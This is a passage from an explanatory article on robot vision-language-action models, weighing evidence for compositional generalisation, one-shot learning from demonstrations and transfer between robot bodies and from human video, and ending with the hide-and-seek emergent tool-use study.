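| Place it in the air fryer | the Franka arm places a bottle in the drawer |
| Close the air fryer | a company robot closes an air fryer, in two recordings |

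Every step therefore had a counterpart in the data, and the Franka recording showed two of them in the right order. The food, the kitchen and the robot's body were different. The mobile robot in the test could not directly use a Franka arm's joint angles, so replaying that recording would not have worked. Still, the task required much less new behavior than the phrase "never seen in training" suggests.

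Press reports disagree about the recordings. BusinessGhana reports two, one of a robot pushing an air fryer closed and one of another robot putting a plastic bottle inside. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* describes a similar pair. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) says the new model closed the air fryer and put the bottle inside, apparently confusing the old recordings with the test. The Decoder gives the same count as the company's web page but attributes it to the technical report.

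The paper gives no count. It reports that the company's robot data included no episodes of the air fryer task, subject to the earlier caveats about outside data and skills recorded under other labels. The figures on the web page include only what a search found, so the true number of relevant recordings could be higher.

Ai and colleagues also anticipate The Decoder's objection when they reply that remixing is the essence of compositional generalisation. This defends the word "compositional" well, but it does not establish how far the new tasks are from the training data. A robot that needs a recording of another robot putting something in an air fryer can do far fewer new tasks than one that needs only recordings involving drawers and potatoes.

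Ai and colleagues could narrow this down by removing every air fryer recording they can find, retraining the model and repeating the coached test. If the robot still succeeded, the case for broad recombination would be much stronger. They do not report doing this, although they did retrain the model for the diversity ablation.

Exame reports that the robot succeeded with the air fryer 5% of the time without instructions on what to do and 95% of the time with human guidance. The text of the paper gives neither number. According to Clubic, Ashwin Balakrishna, one of the researchers, attributed the improvement to rewording the instructions, with no change to the model or its data. If so, the result depends on how long someone searched for wording that worked. A developer who tries many instructions on the test task and keeps the best one measures what the robot can do with expert help, and a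 new customer may get much worse results.

### When known skills fail to combine

The air fryer test does not establish which skills π0.7 already had. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by controlling the fine-tuning data. It defines a skill as an operation and its target, such as picking up the yellow cube or placing an object on the green plate. The demonstrations cover every skill but only some combinations of skills.

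For example, a policy may train on moving the yellow cube to the yellow plate and the green cube to the green plate, then be tested on moving the yellow cube to the green plate. It has practised picking up that cube and placing a cube on that plate, yet VLAs that did well on the demonstrated combinations often struggled with such new ones. Yang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Xie and colleagues that also found VLAs can struggle to combine learned skills.

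Yang and colleagues focus on one cause, which they call a vision shortcut. In the demonstrations, the image alone is often enough to identify the task. Once the gripper holds the yellow cube, it always moves towards the yellow plate next, so the policy can fit the data without using the second half of the instruction. π0.5 and π0.6 may have failed the reversed tasks for the same reason.

Recording every combination would solve the problem, but the number grows quickly. Ten objects and ten destinations make 20 skills and 100 combinations, and a choice of ten buttons to press afterwards would raise that to 30 skills and 1,000 combinations. The team's alternative, CRAFT, reuses existing demonstrations:

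1. It keeps the camera image from a demonstration and changes the instruction to a new combination, such as "yellow cube, green plate".
2. It identifies which skill the robot now needs. If the robot is already holding the yellow cube, this is placing an object on the green plate.
3. It finds a demonstration of that skill in another task, where the correct action is known.
4. It takes the network's internal representation of the skill from step 1 and uses it to predict the action in the demonstration from step 3. If the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the representation.

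The network therefore learns to represent "place on the green plate" in the same way whichever cube the robot has just picked up. It represents the scene separately, because the same skill needs different movements when the plate is somewhere else.

CRAFT improved success on new combinations for three VLAs in two simulated benchmarks and for π0.5 on a real robot, with little loss on the demonstrated combinations. Because CRAFT targets the shortcut, this improvement supports the explanation. However, the method assumes that later steps do not affect the current movement. This is reasonable for cubes but often wrong for cups, because people grip a cup differently when they plan to pour from it than when they plan to stack it.

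These findings are consistent with those for π0.7. Yang and colleagues tested earlier models after fine-tuning them on a narrow set of tasks, whereas π0.7 attempted its new tasks without such fine-tuning. In broad training data, a similar kitchen may appear with dozens of different instructions, so the image alone predicts the task less reliably and the policy is more likely to learn to use the instruction. Narrow fine-tuning could therefore weaken some of the compositional ability that broad training produced, though nobody has shown this for π0.7.

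On 13 October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial service for other companies. Customers upload their own recordings, fine-tune one of the company's models and run it over the internet. One early customer, Almond, had its two-armed robot smoothing the edges of spacers after four days of this work. The announcement refers only to the company's "latest models". π0.7 was still the newest model named in the company's list of releases at the end of October.

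The announcement contains no new tests of tasks the robot wasn't trained to do. According to the announcement, the usual way to improve a robot is to collect demonstrations, train, test, and use the failures to decide what to record next. So the company expects its customers to supply task data, even though it reports 60% to 80% success without any. This is sensible when a robot has to work all day, since a 20% failure rate would be unacceptable on most production lines.

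The service could make it somewhat easier to test new tasks independently. Customers have to join a waiting list, and Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* explains that services of this kind don't give them the weights. Outsiders also wouldn't know what was in the training data, so they couldn't tell how new a task was. GigaBrain-0.7 may be easier to examine, because its developers have promised to release its weights and training code. It has a similar design, with a planner and generated goal images, and Ye and colleagues report signs of new abilities after pretraining on more than 37,000 hours of recordings.

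Customers can run a simpler test themselves. A company that fine-tunes a robot on ten combinations of part and container can test it on a few new combinations of the same parts and containers. If the robot puts each part in the container used in training regardless of the instruction, it has probably learned the shortcut, and more demonstrations of the same ten combinations are unlikely to correct it.

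## New tasks from a single demonstration

Some movements are hard to put into words. It is far easier to show how two Lego bricks fit together than to describe it, according to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026), an announcement from a robotics company. With in-context learning, a person shows the robot a task once, and the robot attempts it without further training. Suppose the task is to unzip a pencil pouch:

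1. A person unzips a pouch while a camera records it.
2. Software places the recording in the policy's input, ahead of the robot's live camera images.
3. The network processes both together. In the recording, the pouch starts closed and ends open, which identifies the goal. In the live images, the pouch lies elsewhere and points another way, so an exact replay of the recorded movement would miss the zip. The network has to find the zip in the present scene and compute movements that suit the robot's own gripper.
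4. The robot carries out the first of these movements, and the network computes the next ones from newer images. The recording stays in the input throughout.

The robot does all of this with the same fixed weights. Imitation learning maximises log *p*(*a* | *o*, *c*), and the recording is part of the context *c*. Once the recording leaves the input, the robot is no better at the task than before, which is why eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* distinguishes in-context learning from persistent learning.

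Four systems from July and August 2026 learn from one demonstration in roughly this way. Generalist announced GEN-1.5 and Skild AI announced S1 in company posts. Papers describe the other two in detail. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) presents work from NVIDIA and two universities, and Zhou and colleagues present Zero-WAM.

| System | Demonstration in the input | Trained to use demonstrations? | Weights that change during use |
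|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1.5 | 3 to 12 seconds of sensor data and movements | no | none |
| S1 | one video of a person | yes | none |
| RoboTTT | one video of a person | yes | a small set that serves as memory |
| Zero-WAM | one video of a person (AI-generated in the simulated tests) | yes | none |

### Training a policy to use the demonstration

A policy may ignore a demonstration in its input, much as some VLAs ignore half of an instruction. During training, the policy can often predict the next movement from the robot's recent images alone, because a gripper moving toward a cup will probably keep going.

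Developers can reduce this problem by choosing training examples in which only the demonstration specifies the task. Skild AI pretrained S1 on recordings of this kind. The demonstration could come from a different scene, camera angle or body, so copying its motions would not have worked. Jiang and colleagues paired human videos with robot recordings of the same electronic circuit and gave every circuit the same text instruction, "assemble circuit", so only the video showed which circuit to build.

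Such pairs are expensive to collect by hand. The most varied earlier dataset that Zhou and colleagues list covers 344 tasks. They instead produced 74,200 pairs by using image and video generators to turn existing robot recordings into videos of human hands doing the same tasks, often with different objects and backgrounds.

During training, Zero-WAM also had to predict several later parts of the robot's video, not just the next one. Recent images give little information about what the scene will look like many steps later, so the network has to use the human video. With these added predictions, success on the seven withheld simulated tasks rose from 28.6% to 47.0%. A version trained and run on text alone reached 39.4%. Without the added predictions, human videos produced worse results than text, so adding demonstrations to the training data does not by itself teach a policy to use them.

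### GEN-1.5 and an ability that nobody trained for

Generalist took none of these measures, and says it did not design GEN-1.5 or its training to encourage in-context learning. It pretrained the model for over eight months on continuous recordings of physical activity from homes, warehouses, factories and other places. Adding a demonstration to the input even introduces something that never occurred in training, an abrupt jump from one time and place to another.

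GEN-1.5's input covers 30 seconds, so a 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the robot's own recent observations. People record most demonstrations with a pair of handheld grippers, which capture movements as well as images. This gives GEN-1.5 more information than a policy given only video, although Generalist reports that the robot can sometimes copy the movements of a person's bare hands.

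The company tested ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts on average. Generalist also fine-tuned the model for ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, which raised the average to 83%. Earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands of steps to fine-tune. On one task, a single step on one minute of data gave a 66.5% success rate.

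Ten fine-tuning steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has. That may be right, but the small change is weak evidence for it. Ten steps of ordinary size can't move any network's weights very far, and a small change across many weights can still alter the output a lot.

Generalist offers two possible explanations for the in-context learning, both borrowed from research on language models:

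- **Bursts of rare activities.** A few activities are very common in the recordings and a great many are rare, but the rare ones may come in bursts. A warehouse worker might seal 20 boxes of an unusual shape in a row, and nobody else in the data may ever seal one like it. A network can't memorise every such activity, so it predicts the next movement better if it uses the last few repetitions.
- **Repeated cycles.** Physical work often repeats, and the model may have learned to continue any repeating pattern. It would then treat the demonstration as the first cycle and the live scene as the start of the second.

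Neither explanation is established, and Generalist says the cause is difficult to pinpoint. Pretraining a smaller model on recordings without the repetitions could test both. If that model still learned from demonstrations, both explanations would be much less plausible.

It is also unclear how much the demonstrations contributed to the 59% success rate, because the text of the announcement gives no rate for the same tasks without a demonstration. A robot with a jar in front of it might twist off the lid anyway, because people in the recordings usually do that with jars. In one video, GEN-1.5 unzips a pouch and then, after a second demonstration, takes money out of it. This suggests that the demonstration matters, but the robot may also have acted differently because the pouch was now open. A better test would use the same starting scene with two different demonstrations, or with none.

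Generalist says it did not engineer the ten tasks into the pretraining data beforehand, but it does not claim they were absent. If the company's figures are right, the result is good evidence that a demonstration can quickly call up a skill, but it does not establish that the model can succeed at tasks it was never trained on. The announcement similarly describes the adaptation as close to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

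Two other results are harder to explain as recall of a familiar recording. When its input contained separate demonstrations of unzipping the pouch and taking out the money, GEN-1.5 did one task after the other and made connecting movements that neither demonstration contained. It also followed demonstrations recorded in a simulator, although its pretraining included no simulated data. Generalist gives no success rates for either result.

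### Video or language: the S1 study

Skild AI's demonstrations of S1 show a robot potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The company says none of these tasks was in the training data. The tasks last up to ten minutes and include unfamiliar actions such as digging a hole in soil. For the plant task, a person recorded a video from 9:16 to 9:22 pm, and the robot began work at 9:27.

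Skild AI also compared video with language as a way to specify tasks. It trained two kinds of policy, one prompted with a video demonstration and the other with a written instruction. Both used the same data, the same amount of computing, and the same design except for the part that processes the prompt. The company repeated the comparison with datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 hours.

On tasks from the training data, language scored higher than video at 1,000 hours, 53% to 43%. A video contains far more detail than a sentence, and a policy with little training data can learn to rely on irrelevant details. With more data, video overtook language. eesel AI's *Skild AI S1*, a post on a software vendor's blog, reports scores of 96% for video and 89% for language at 100,000 hours.

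The difference was much larger on tasks that were not in the training data. At 100,000 hours, the video-prompted policy scored 66% and the language-prompted one 9%. Skild AI gives two reasons. A video shows the policy how to make a motion it has never made, while the words "flip the pancake" do not describe that motion. A video also shows the order of the steps in a long task that may have no short instruction.

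The second reason makes the comparison harder to interpret, because Skild AI does not report how detailed the written instructions were. If the language policy received only "pot the plant" while the other policy received a video of every step, the gap partly reflects how much information each received. π0.7 did much better on its kitchen tasks when a coach gave it one instruction at a time. Testing a third policy with written instructions for each step would show how much of the 57-point gap comes from information about the order of the steps and how much from the motion shown in the video.

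Skild AI also fine-tuned the language policy on between 1 and 2,000 teleoperated recordings of a new task. By interpolating between the dataset sizes it tested, the company estimated that the policy needed about 380 recordings to match the 66% reached from one video. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, equates this with 50 to 100 hours of teleoperation, or roughly 8 to 16 minutes per recording. With 2,000 recordings, the fine-tuned policy reached 86%, so a developer who needs high reliability still has reason to collect that many.

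The 380 figure applies only to this pair of policies. A language policy that started above 9%, or learned more from each recording, would need fewer. GEN-1.5 reached 83% with about 50 demonstrations, though on much shorter tasks that were scored differently.

In another test, Skild AI varied how much the robot's scene differed from the demonstration. S1 still worked when the objects were up to 30 cm away from their places in the video and turned by 45 degrees, and when different objects with the same use replaced them. Its success fell substantially only when the robot had to do half of the actions with the opposite arm. The tolerance of changes to the objects rules out simple replay and would be expected if S1 adapts the demonstrated plan to the scene. But the drop with the opposite arm suggests that S1 depends on how the demonstrator did the task as well as on the goal.

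### Why 66% is not a rate of finished tasks

The 66% is the average success rate per step, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If S1 failed to dig a hole for the plant, a person could dig it, and S1 could still earn credit for putting the plant in. As The Rundown AI observes, the score doesn't measure how often the robot could complete a whole job without help.

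If each step succeeded 66% of the time, independently of the others, a robot working without help would complete ten steps in a row in about 1.6% of attempts (0.66¹⁰). A ten-minute task has dozens of steps. This calculation is only an illustration, because S1's real success rate could be much higher or lower.

An average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the robot succeeds at 95% of steps in half the tasks and 37% in the other half. The average is still 66%, but the robot would finish about 60% of the ten-step tasks in the first half and almost none in the second, or 30% overall. If every task instead contained one step that S1 nearly always fails, the robot would finish almost none of them. Human help also affects later steps. For example, a person who corrects a badly placed pot makes it easier for the robot to water the plant.

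The four filmed tasks show that S1 can finish long tasks at least sometimes. Skild AI does not report how many attempts the filmed tasks took, or how many tasks and attempts the 66% is based on.

Neither company's figures had independent confirmation when they appeared, as Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* and TecnoAndroid's *Skild AI, il robot impara un compito guardando un solo video* point out. No outside test seems to have followed. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that outsiders can't try S1 and that Skild AI has not published a paper on it. It places the 66% in the weakest class of evidence in the field, partly because it mistakenly attributes the number to the four filmed tasks. The number comes from a separate internal benchmark, but nobody outside the company can inspect that benchmark either, so the main criticism holds.

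DataNorth also advises developers with less than about 1,000 hours of data to keep using language. The threshold is probably higher for familiar tasks, because language was still ten points ahead at 1,000 hours.

### RoboTTT: weights as memory

A ten-minute demonstration contains thousands of camera images. If a policy keeps all of them in its input, each decision takes longer as the history grows. Jiang and colleagues instead store the history in a small network inside the policy. This network's weights, called fast weights, change as the robot watches the demonstration and performs the task, while the policy's other weights stay fixed.

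At each time step *t*, the policy computes a key *k* and a value *v* from its current input. The key works like a label and the value like the content to store under it. One gradient step then adjusts the fast weights *W* so that the small network *f* produces the value when it receives the key:

*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ − *η* ∇‖*f*(*k*ₜ) − *v*ₜ‖²

To retrieve information, the policy feeds a query *q* into the updated network and uses the output *f*(*q*) to choose its actions. As a simplified example, the network might store "lamp" under the key "battery in place" from a human video. Once the robot has placed the battery, its query resembles that key and the network returns "lamp". Real keys and values are long lists of numbers without such clear meanings, and training determines what the network stores.

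The fast weights return to the same starting values before each new attempt, so they act as a memory of the current episode and not as lasting training. Because they change during an attempt, this is not strictly in-context learning with fixed weights. The memory stays the same size however long the history is. The team trained it on histories of up to 8,000 time steps, about four and a half minutes.

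The one-shot test used a toy circuit kit with 80 configurations that differ in parts, number of pieces and assembly order. RoboTTT trained on 20 of them, with 5 to 20 human videos of each, and the team tested it on the others. After one video of an unfamiliar circuit, the robot assembled it correctly in 6 of 10 attempts. A policy with simpler memory failed all ten, usually because it picked the wrong parts or order. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference, but with ten attempts the 95% confidence interval for RoboTTT's success rate runs from 31% to 83%.

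The new circuits needed the same kinds of movement as the old ones, so this tested whether the robot could recombine movements it had already learned. Written instructions that named the circuit worked about as well as the video, with 13 successes in 20 attempts. A video may add little to a written instruction when the task is this short and its parts have names.

The robot's own mistakes can also serve as context. Jiang and colleagues recorded 100 attempts at assembling a toy car in which a person took over whenever the robot went wrong. Fine-tuning on the person's corrections alone raised the scores of the two policies with memory by an average of 13% over their earlier scores. When the policies also received the preceding mistakes as context, but still learned to imitate only the corrections, the average gain was 33%. After this training, when RoboTTT missed a screw with its drill, it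 could lift its arm and try again without help.

### Zero-WAM: how much the video adds

Zero-WAM uses a human video to predict what the robot's own cameras should show next. A second part of the network then computes the movements that would produce those images. This second part never receives the human video, so its task is one it already learned from ordinary robot data.

On the withheld simulated tasks, Zero-WAM scored 29.5 points higher than the strongest baseline, LingBot-VA, which worked from text. In further tests, a text-only version of Zero-WAM scored 22.0 points higher than LingBot-VA, and video added the remaining 7.5 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the text-only version's lead to pretraining data that was balanced more evenly across tasks than the original collections, which had many near-identical recordings of a few tasks.

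Human videos helped much more when the policy had not been pretrained on robot data. A policy trained only on the simulator's 43 other tasks succeeded in 11.0% of attempts with text and 36.4% with human videos. Broad robot data and a good demonstration can therefore partly replace each other.

The success rates behind these averages also varied widely by task. Zero-WAM placed an empty cup correctly in 84.9% of attempts but stacked three blocks in only 9.0%. The simulated test was slightly artificial, because the team generated the human videos from robot recordings of the withheld tasks. The policy did not train on those recordings, but someone with a truly new task would have none and would have to film a person.

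The team used a real two-armed robot to test new combinations within three families of tasks, with 30 attempts at each. LingBot-VA received detailed written descriptions.

| Task family | LingBot-VA with text | Zero-WAM with video |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 13 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Move three objects in a given order | 3 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Insert two table legs in given holes | 0 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

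The difference on the first family could easily be due to chance. The other two gaps are larger, and those tasks require the robot to follow a particular order or match each leg to the right hole, which a video shows directly. But Zero-WAM also had the better-balanced pretraining, and the team did not test the model's text-only version on the real robot, so the video's contribution to those results is unknown.

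## Transfer between robot bodies and from human video

A video of a person doing a task does not contain the commands a robot needs, because the person has a different body. The same problem arises between two robots. Suppose a robot arm has two segments of 30 cm and must reach a drawer handle 50 cm from its shoulder. For an arm with equal segments,

reach = 2 × segment length × cos(elbow bend / 2)

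so the arm has to bend its elbow by 67 degrees. A larger arm with segments of 50 cm would have to bend its elbow by 120 degrees to reach the same handle. If an engineer copied the 67 degrees to the larger arm, its gripper would end up 83 cm from the shoulder, far beyond the handle.

An engineer can avoid this error by recording the gripper's position instead of the joint angles. Software then uses inverse kinematics to calculate the angles for each robot. This solves only part of the problem, because the robots still differ in what their cameras see, how quickly their arms respond and which grasps they can make. When Ai and colleagues moved tasks between robots with their earlier models, gripper commands worked about as well as joint commands.

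### What different bodies can share

*Training Vision-Language-Action Models with Dense Embodied Chain-of-Thought Supervision* (2026) points out that recognising objects and planning the steps of a task are largely the same on every robot. A policy that has learned to find a drawer in one robot's images can use much of that knowledge on another robot. Goals can also transfer, as text or as pictures of the finished step, but movements are harder to transfer.

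One approach is to train a policy on pooled recordings from many robots so that it learns what they have in common. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), a project involving 21 institutions, introduced the dataset behind RT-X, with over a million recorded robot movements. Results have been mixed. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies trained on data from several robots often did little better than policies trained only on the target robot's data.

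Sridhar and colleagues tested whether extra labels on the recordings could help skills transfer between robot arms. They trained VLAs on three simulated arms, then fine-tuned them for other arms with 50 demonstrations per task. The policies learned to predict the robot's actions along with descriptions that look similar for any robot body: the gripper's path across the camera image, a phrase such as "move left and down", and a box around the relevant object. The gripper's path helped most. The policies did not have to produce these descriptions while controlling the robot, so most of the benefit came from learning to predict them during training.

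The team then fine-tuned policies for two real arms. Without the labels, pretraining on the simulated robots improved task progress by only 7% over training on the target robot alone. Adding the labels improved it by a further 28%. But the simulated robots all worked in similar scenes with similar camera positions, so the labels may help less with messier data.

Other researchers remove the differences between bodies from the policy's input or output. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) covers the gripper in the wrist camera's image with a mask. A policy trained this way with one type of gripper worked on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand without further training. In *KITE* (2026), a shared policy predicts which contacts to make with an object, and a separate part converts them into commands for a particular robot. That part learns from a model of the robot's joints,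 so nobody has to record demonstrations on a new robot.

### Robot actions as phrases

*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) uses language as the common form for robot actions. Software converts each chunk of recorded gripper movement into a short phrase, such as "move forward 5 cm" or "tilt forward 45 degrees", without human labelling. A pretrained vision-language model then learns to predict the phrase from the camera images and the instruction. Because the model already handles words and distances, this training should disturb its earlier knowledge less than training on arbitrary action codes would.

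Writing out phrases would be too slow to control a robot, so the team's model, LAP-3B, also has an action expert that uses the larger network's internal features to produce 25 commands a second. The phrases are used only during training, to shape those features.

The team tested LAP-3B on three single-arm robots that were not in its training data. Each robot attempted two tasks, with 20 trials per task. The tasks included sorting objects into a basket, pulling a tissue from a box and pouring from a bowl. LAP-3B completed over 50% of its attempts on average. The publicly released VLAs in the comparison almost always failed, including a version of π0.5 that had done well on a robot from its own training data.

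The team also trained a model on the same data and with the same design, but with π0.5's compressed action codes instead of phrases, which allows a fairer comparison. LAP-3B succeeded about twice as often as this model on the unfamiliar robots, a lead of roughly 30 percentage points. It also led by about 15 points on a familiar robot, so only part of its advantage is specific to new bodies.

One of the three robots was more familiar than the others because it was a Franka arm, a type already in the training data, though with a different gripper and wrist camera. The tests also covered only simple tasks with one arm. The team fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from the new robot for hanging a roll of tape on a rack and for folding a towel.

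Zha and colleagues argue that hardware costs limit how many bodies a real dataset can cover. *OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) gets around this limit by training on one million simulated robot bodies. OmniAct receives a description of each robot's joints and how they connect, whereas LocoFormer has to infer such properties from recent movements. In 2,000 simulated attempts with new bodies in new scenes, OmniAct succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 17.8% for π0.5 and 57.9% for the strongest baseline. On one real robot new to it, its success rate was nearly twice that of the next best method.

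### Folding shirts on a different robot

In the best-known test of transfer between robot bodies, Physical Intelligence tested whether its π0.7 model could fold laundry on an industrial robot with two UR5e arms. Most of the company's folding data came from much lighter two-armed robots. The model's training data included other tasks on the UR5e robot, but no laundry folding.

Each attempt started with a T-shirt flat on the table. The robot earned one point for each of three folds whose edge lay within 5 inches (13 cm) of the intended line, and up to three more for the quality of the result. An attempt counted as a success only if it earned all six points.

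For comparison, ten operators tried to fold shirts by controlling the same UR5e arms remotely. They were among the most experienced 2% of the company's operators, with an average of 375 hours across all its robots. They knew the lighter robots well but had never tried to fold a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up, under the same time limit and scoring rules as the model.

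| | Success rate | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with generated goal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

The model and the operators had similar success rates, but the model's failures tended to come earlier or be more serious. If progress is the share of the six points earned, every success counts as 100%, and the model's failed attempts must then have averaged about 28% of the points and the operators' about 53%.

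The test was also too small to rule out a substantial difference between the model and the operators. With 30 attempts and a success rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%. With exactly 30 attempts, 24 successes would give 80.0% and 25 would give 83.3%, so either the 80.6% rate or the number of attempts must be slightly off.

The human operators were skilled, but they were making their first few attempts at an awkward task. They would probably improve with practice, so the result does not show that π0.7 folds as well as an operator who is used to folding with the UR5e. Physical Intelligence ran both the model's trials and the operators' trials, with its own model, staff and scoring rules. The Decoder's report attributed the figures to the company.

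π0.7 did not simply copy the movements from the lighter robots. On those, operators often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the position of the larger arms. It may have combined what it knew about folding with grasps from other UR5e tasks. Goal images improved its results considerably, and Ai and colleagues think the image generator could work out which grasps and cloth shapes would be reasonable for the new robot. Part of the transfer therefore probably took place in the image generator.

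Easier tests give some idea of how transfer gets harder as the robots' bodies differ more. When the data for setting a table came from several kinds of robot, π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well on a two-armed robot that had no data for that task. When the data came only from the large UR5e robot and the smaller robot had to do the task, π0.5 did poorly, but the two newer models still did well. The bodies differed most when a single UR5e arm had to put shirts in a paper bag, a task the small two-armed robot had done by holding the bag open with one arm and putting the shirt in with the other. π0.7 did it by reaching in from above with the single arm, and clearly outperformed both earlier models.

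### Adding human video to the training data

Recording human hands is far cheaper than operating robots. Zhou and colleagues use human video as a prompt for a policy with fixed weights. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and the Georgia Institute of Technology instead trained on human video in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026.

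The team treated the human body as one more kind of robot:

1. People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist while they repeated a task, for three to five hours per task.
2. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and calculated a position and angle for the palm, as if it were a gripper. It also estimated how the person moved around. The team did not try to measure how far the hand was open, so the policy learned to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.
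3. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on an equal mix of the human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. A second version received only the robot recordings.

In each test, one important element appeared only in the human video.

| Robot's task | Element found only in human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bottles on a spice rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
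| Tidy a dresser | the bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

For the eggs, the percentages measure sorting accuracy. The policy trained without human video scored 57%, little better than guessing, because it placed eggs in the two cartons more or less at random.

### When human video starts to help

To find out what made this transfer possible, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of pretraining. They started from the vision-language model alone, then used 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the combinations of scenes and tasks recorded on the target robot types. The last version also included data from other robots. After each kind of pretraining, they fine-tuned one policy with human video and one without, and subtracted the second score from the first.

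Human video did not help with no robot pretraining or only 25% of it. For the dresser, it brought no gain even at 50% and may have hurt performance. It clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and data from other robots increased the gains further. Egg sorting best shows that broader robot pretraining helped the policy learn from human video. More pretraining soon stopped improving the policy that had only robot data, but it kept improving the one with human video.

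Exactly where transfer appears is less certain. The team made only 20 to 40 attempts per condition, and the spice and dresser tasks gave no credit for partial success, so steady progress could look like a jump. More combinations of scenes and tasks probably also meant more recordings. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), its own account of the study, Physical Intelligence credits both the quantity and the diversity of the data.

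The team also compared how the fine-tuned policies represented human and robot recordings. They passed images from both through each network, averaged part of its output, and used t-SNE to plot each result as a point, with similar results close together. The human and robot points formed separate groups when there was little pretraining but overlapped when pretraining was broad. This suggests that the broadly pretrained network represented a task in much the same way whether a human or a robot performed it. The overlap grew along with the transfer, but the plots alone can't establish that it caused the transfer.

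Human video mostly taught the policy what to do. In the dresser task, errors such as choosing the wrong step or the wrong place for an object fell from 62% to 23%. Dexterity errors, such as missed grasps, rose from 12% to 26%, perhaps because the policy got far enough in the task to make them. In egg sorting, however, human video mainly reduced clumsy placements.

In the table-clearing task, human video was roughly as useful for training as 400 demonstrations from another robot, a UR5 arm. Both improved the target robot's performance, but neither helped as much as data from the target robot itself. In the egg and dresser tasks, human video was almost as useful as the target robot's own data.

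Video without recorded robot actions may also help. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) reports that a model learned to hit a block with a hammer using only video of that task, while its action data came from other tasks. Video of a different robot doing the new tasks worked nearly as well as video of the same robot.

### New pairings of task and body

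A robot can attempt a task that its model was never trained to do with that body, even if the training data included the task and the body separately. π0.7's training data included shirt folding and other tasks on the UR5e, but no examples of the UR5e folding shirts.

| Test | The robot's body | The goal |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folding shirts | familiar from other tasks | familiar from other robots |
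| LAP-3B on three new arms | new | common types of task |
| OmniAct in simulation | new | familiar types of task |
| π0.5 sorting eggs | familiar | familiar only from human video |

Transfer between robot bodies can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Teaching ten robots to achieve 100 goals takes 1,000 sets of demonstrations if every robot needs its own, but only 100 if each goal needs recording on just one robot. A company could also record demonstrations on light robots that are easy to control and then use the skill on heavy industrial arms.

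But success with a new pairing of body and task is little evidence that a robot can pursue a new goal. π0.7 already had many examples of the order of folds in a shirt and of how cloth behaves. Scooping rice without any recordings of that task requires a different kind of transfer. The 60% to 80% success that Ai and colleagues report for π0.7 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. None of the four tests in the table clearly combined an unfamiliar body with an unfamiliar goal.

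## Behaviours that nobody trained for

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose a task and counted the robot's successes. Robots and simulated agents also do things that nobody planned to test. Such a behaviour is an unexpected capability only if the developers neither trained for it nor predicted it. Both conditions are hard to check, because developers rarely know everything in a large training set and seldom write down their predictions.

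A surprising behaviour can have several explanations. The policy may have learned a skill absent from its training data, or combined familiar skills in a new way, as π0.7 may have done when it changed its grasp to fold shirts on a larger robot. In a simulator, it may have exploited an error in the physics. The developers may also have overlooked an example of the behaviour in the training data.

### Hide-and-seek

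In the best-documented case, the agents had no examples to copy. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. The agents were spheres that could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

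A game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for going too far outside the play area, and they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. They still learned to use both:

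| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers move ramps to the shelters and climb in |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
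| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Each new strategy changed the problem for the other team. For example, once the hiders sat in a closed shelter, a seeker that only chased them earned no points, so using a ramp became worthwhile.

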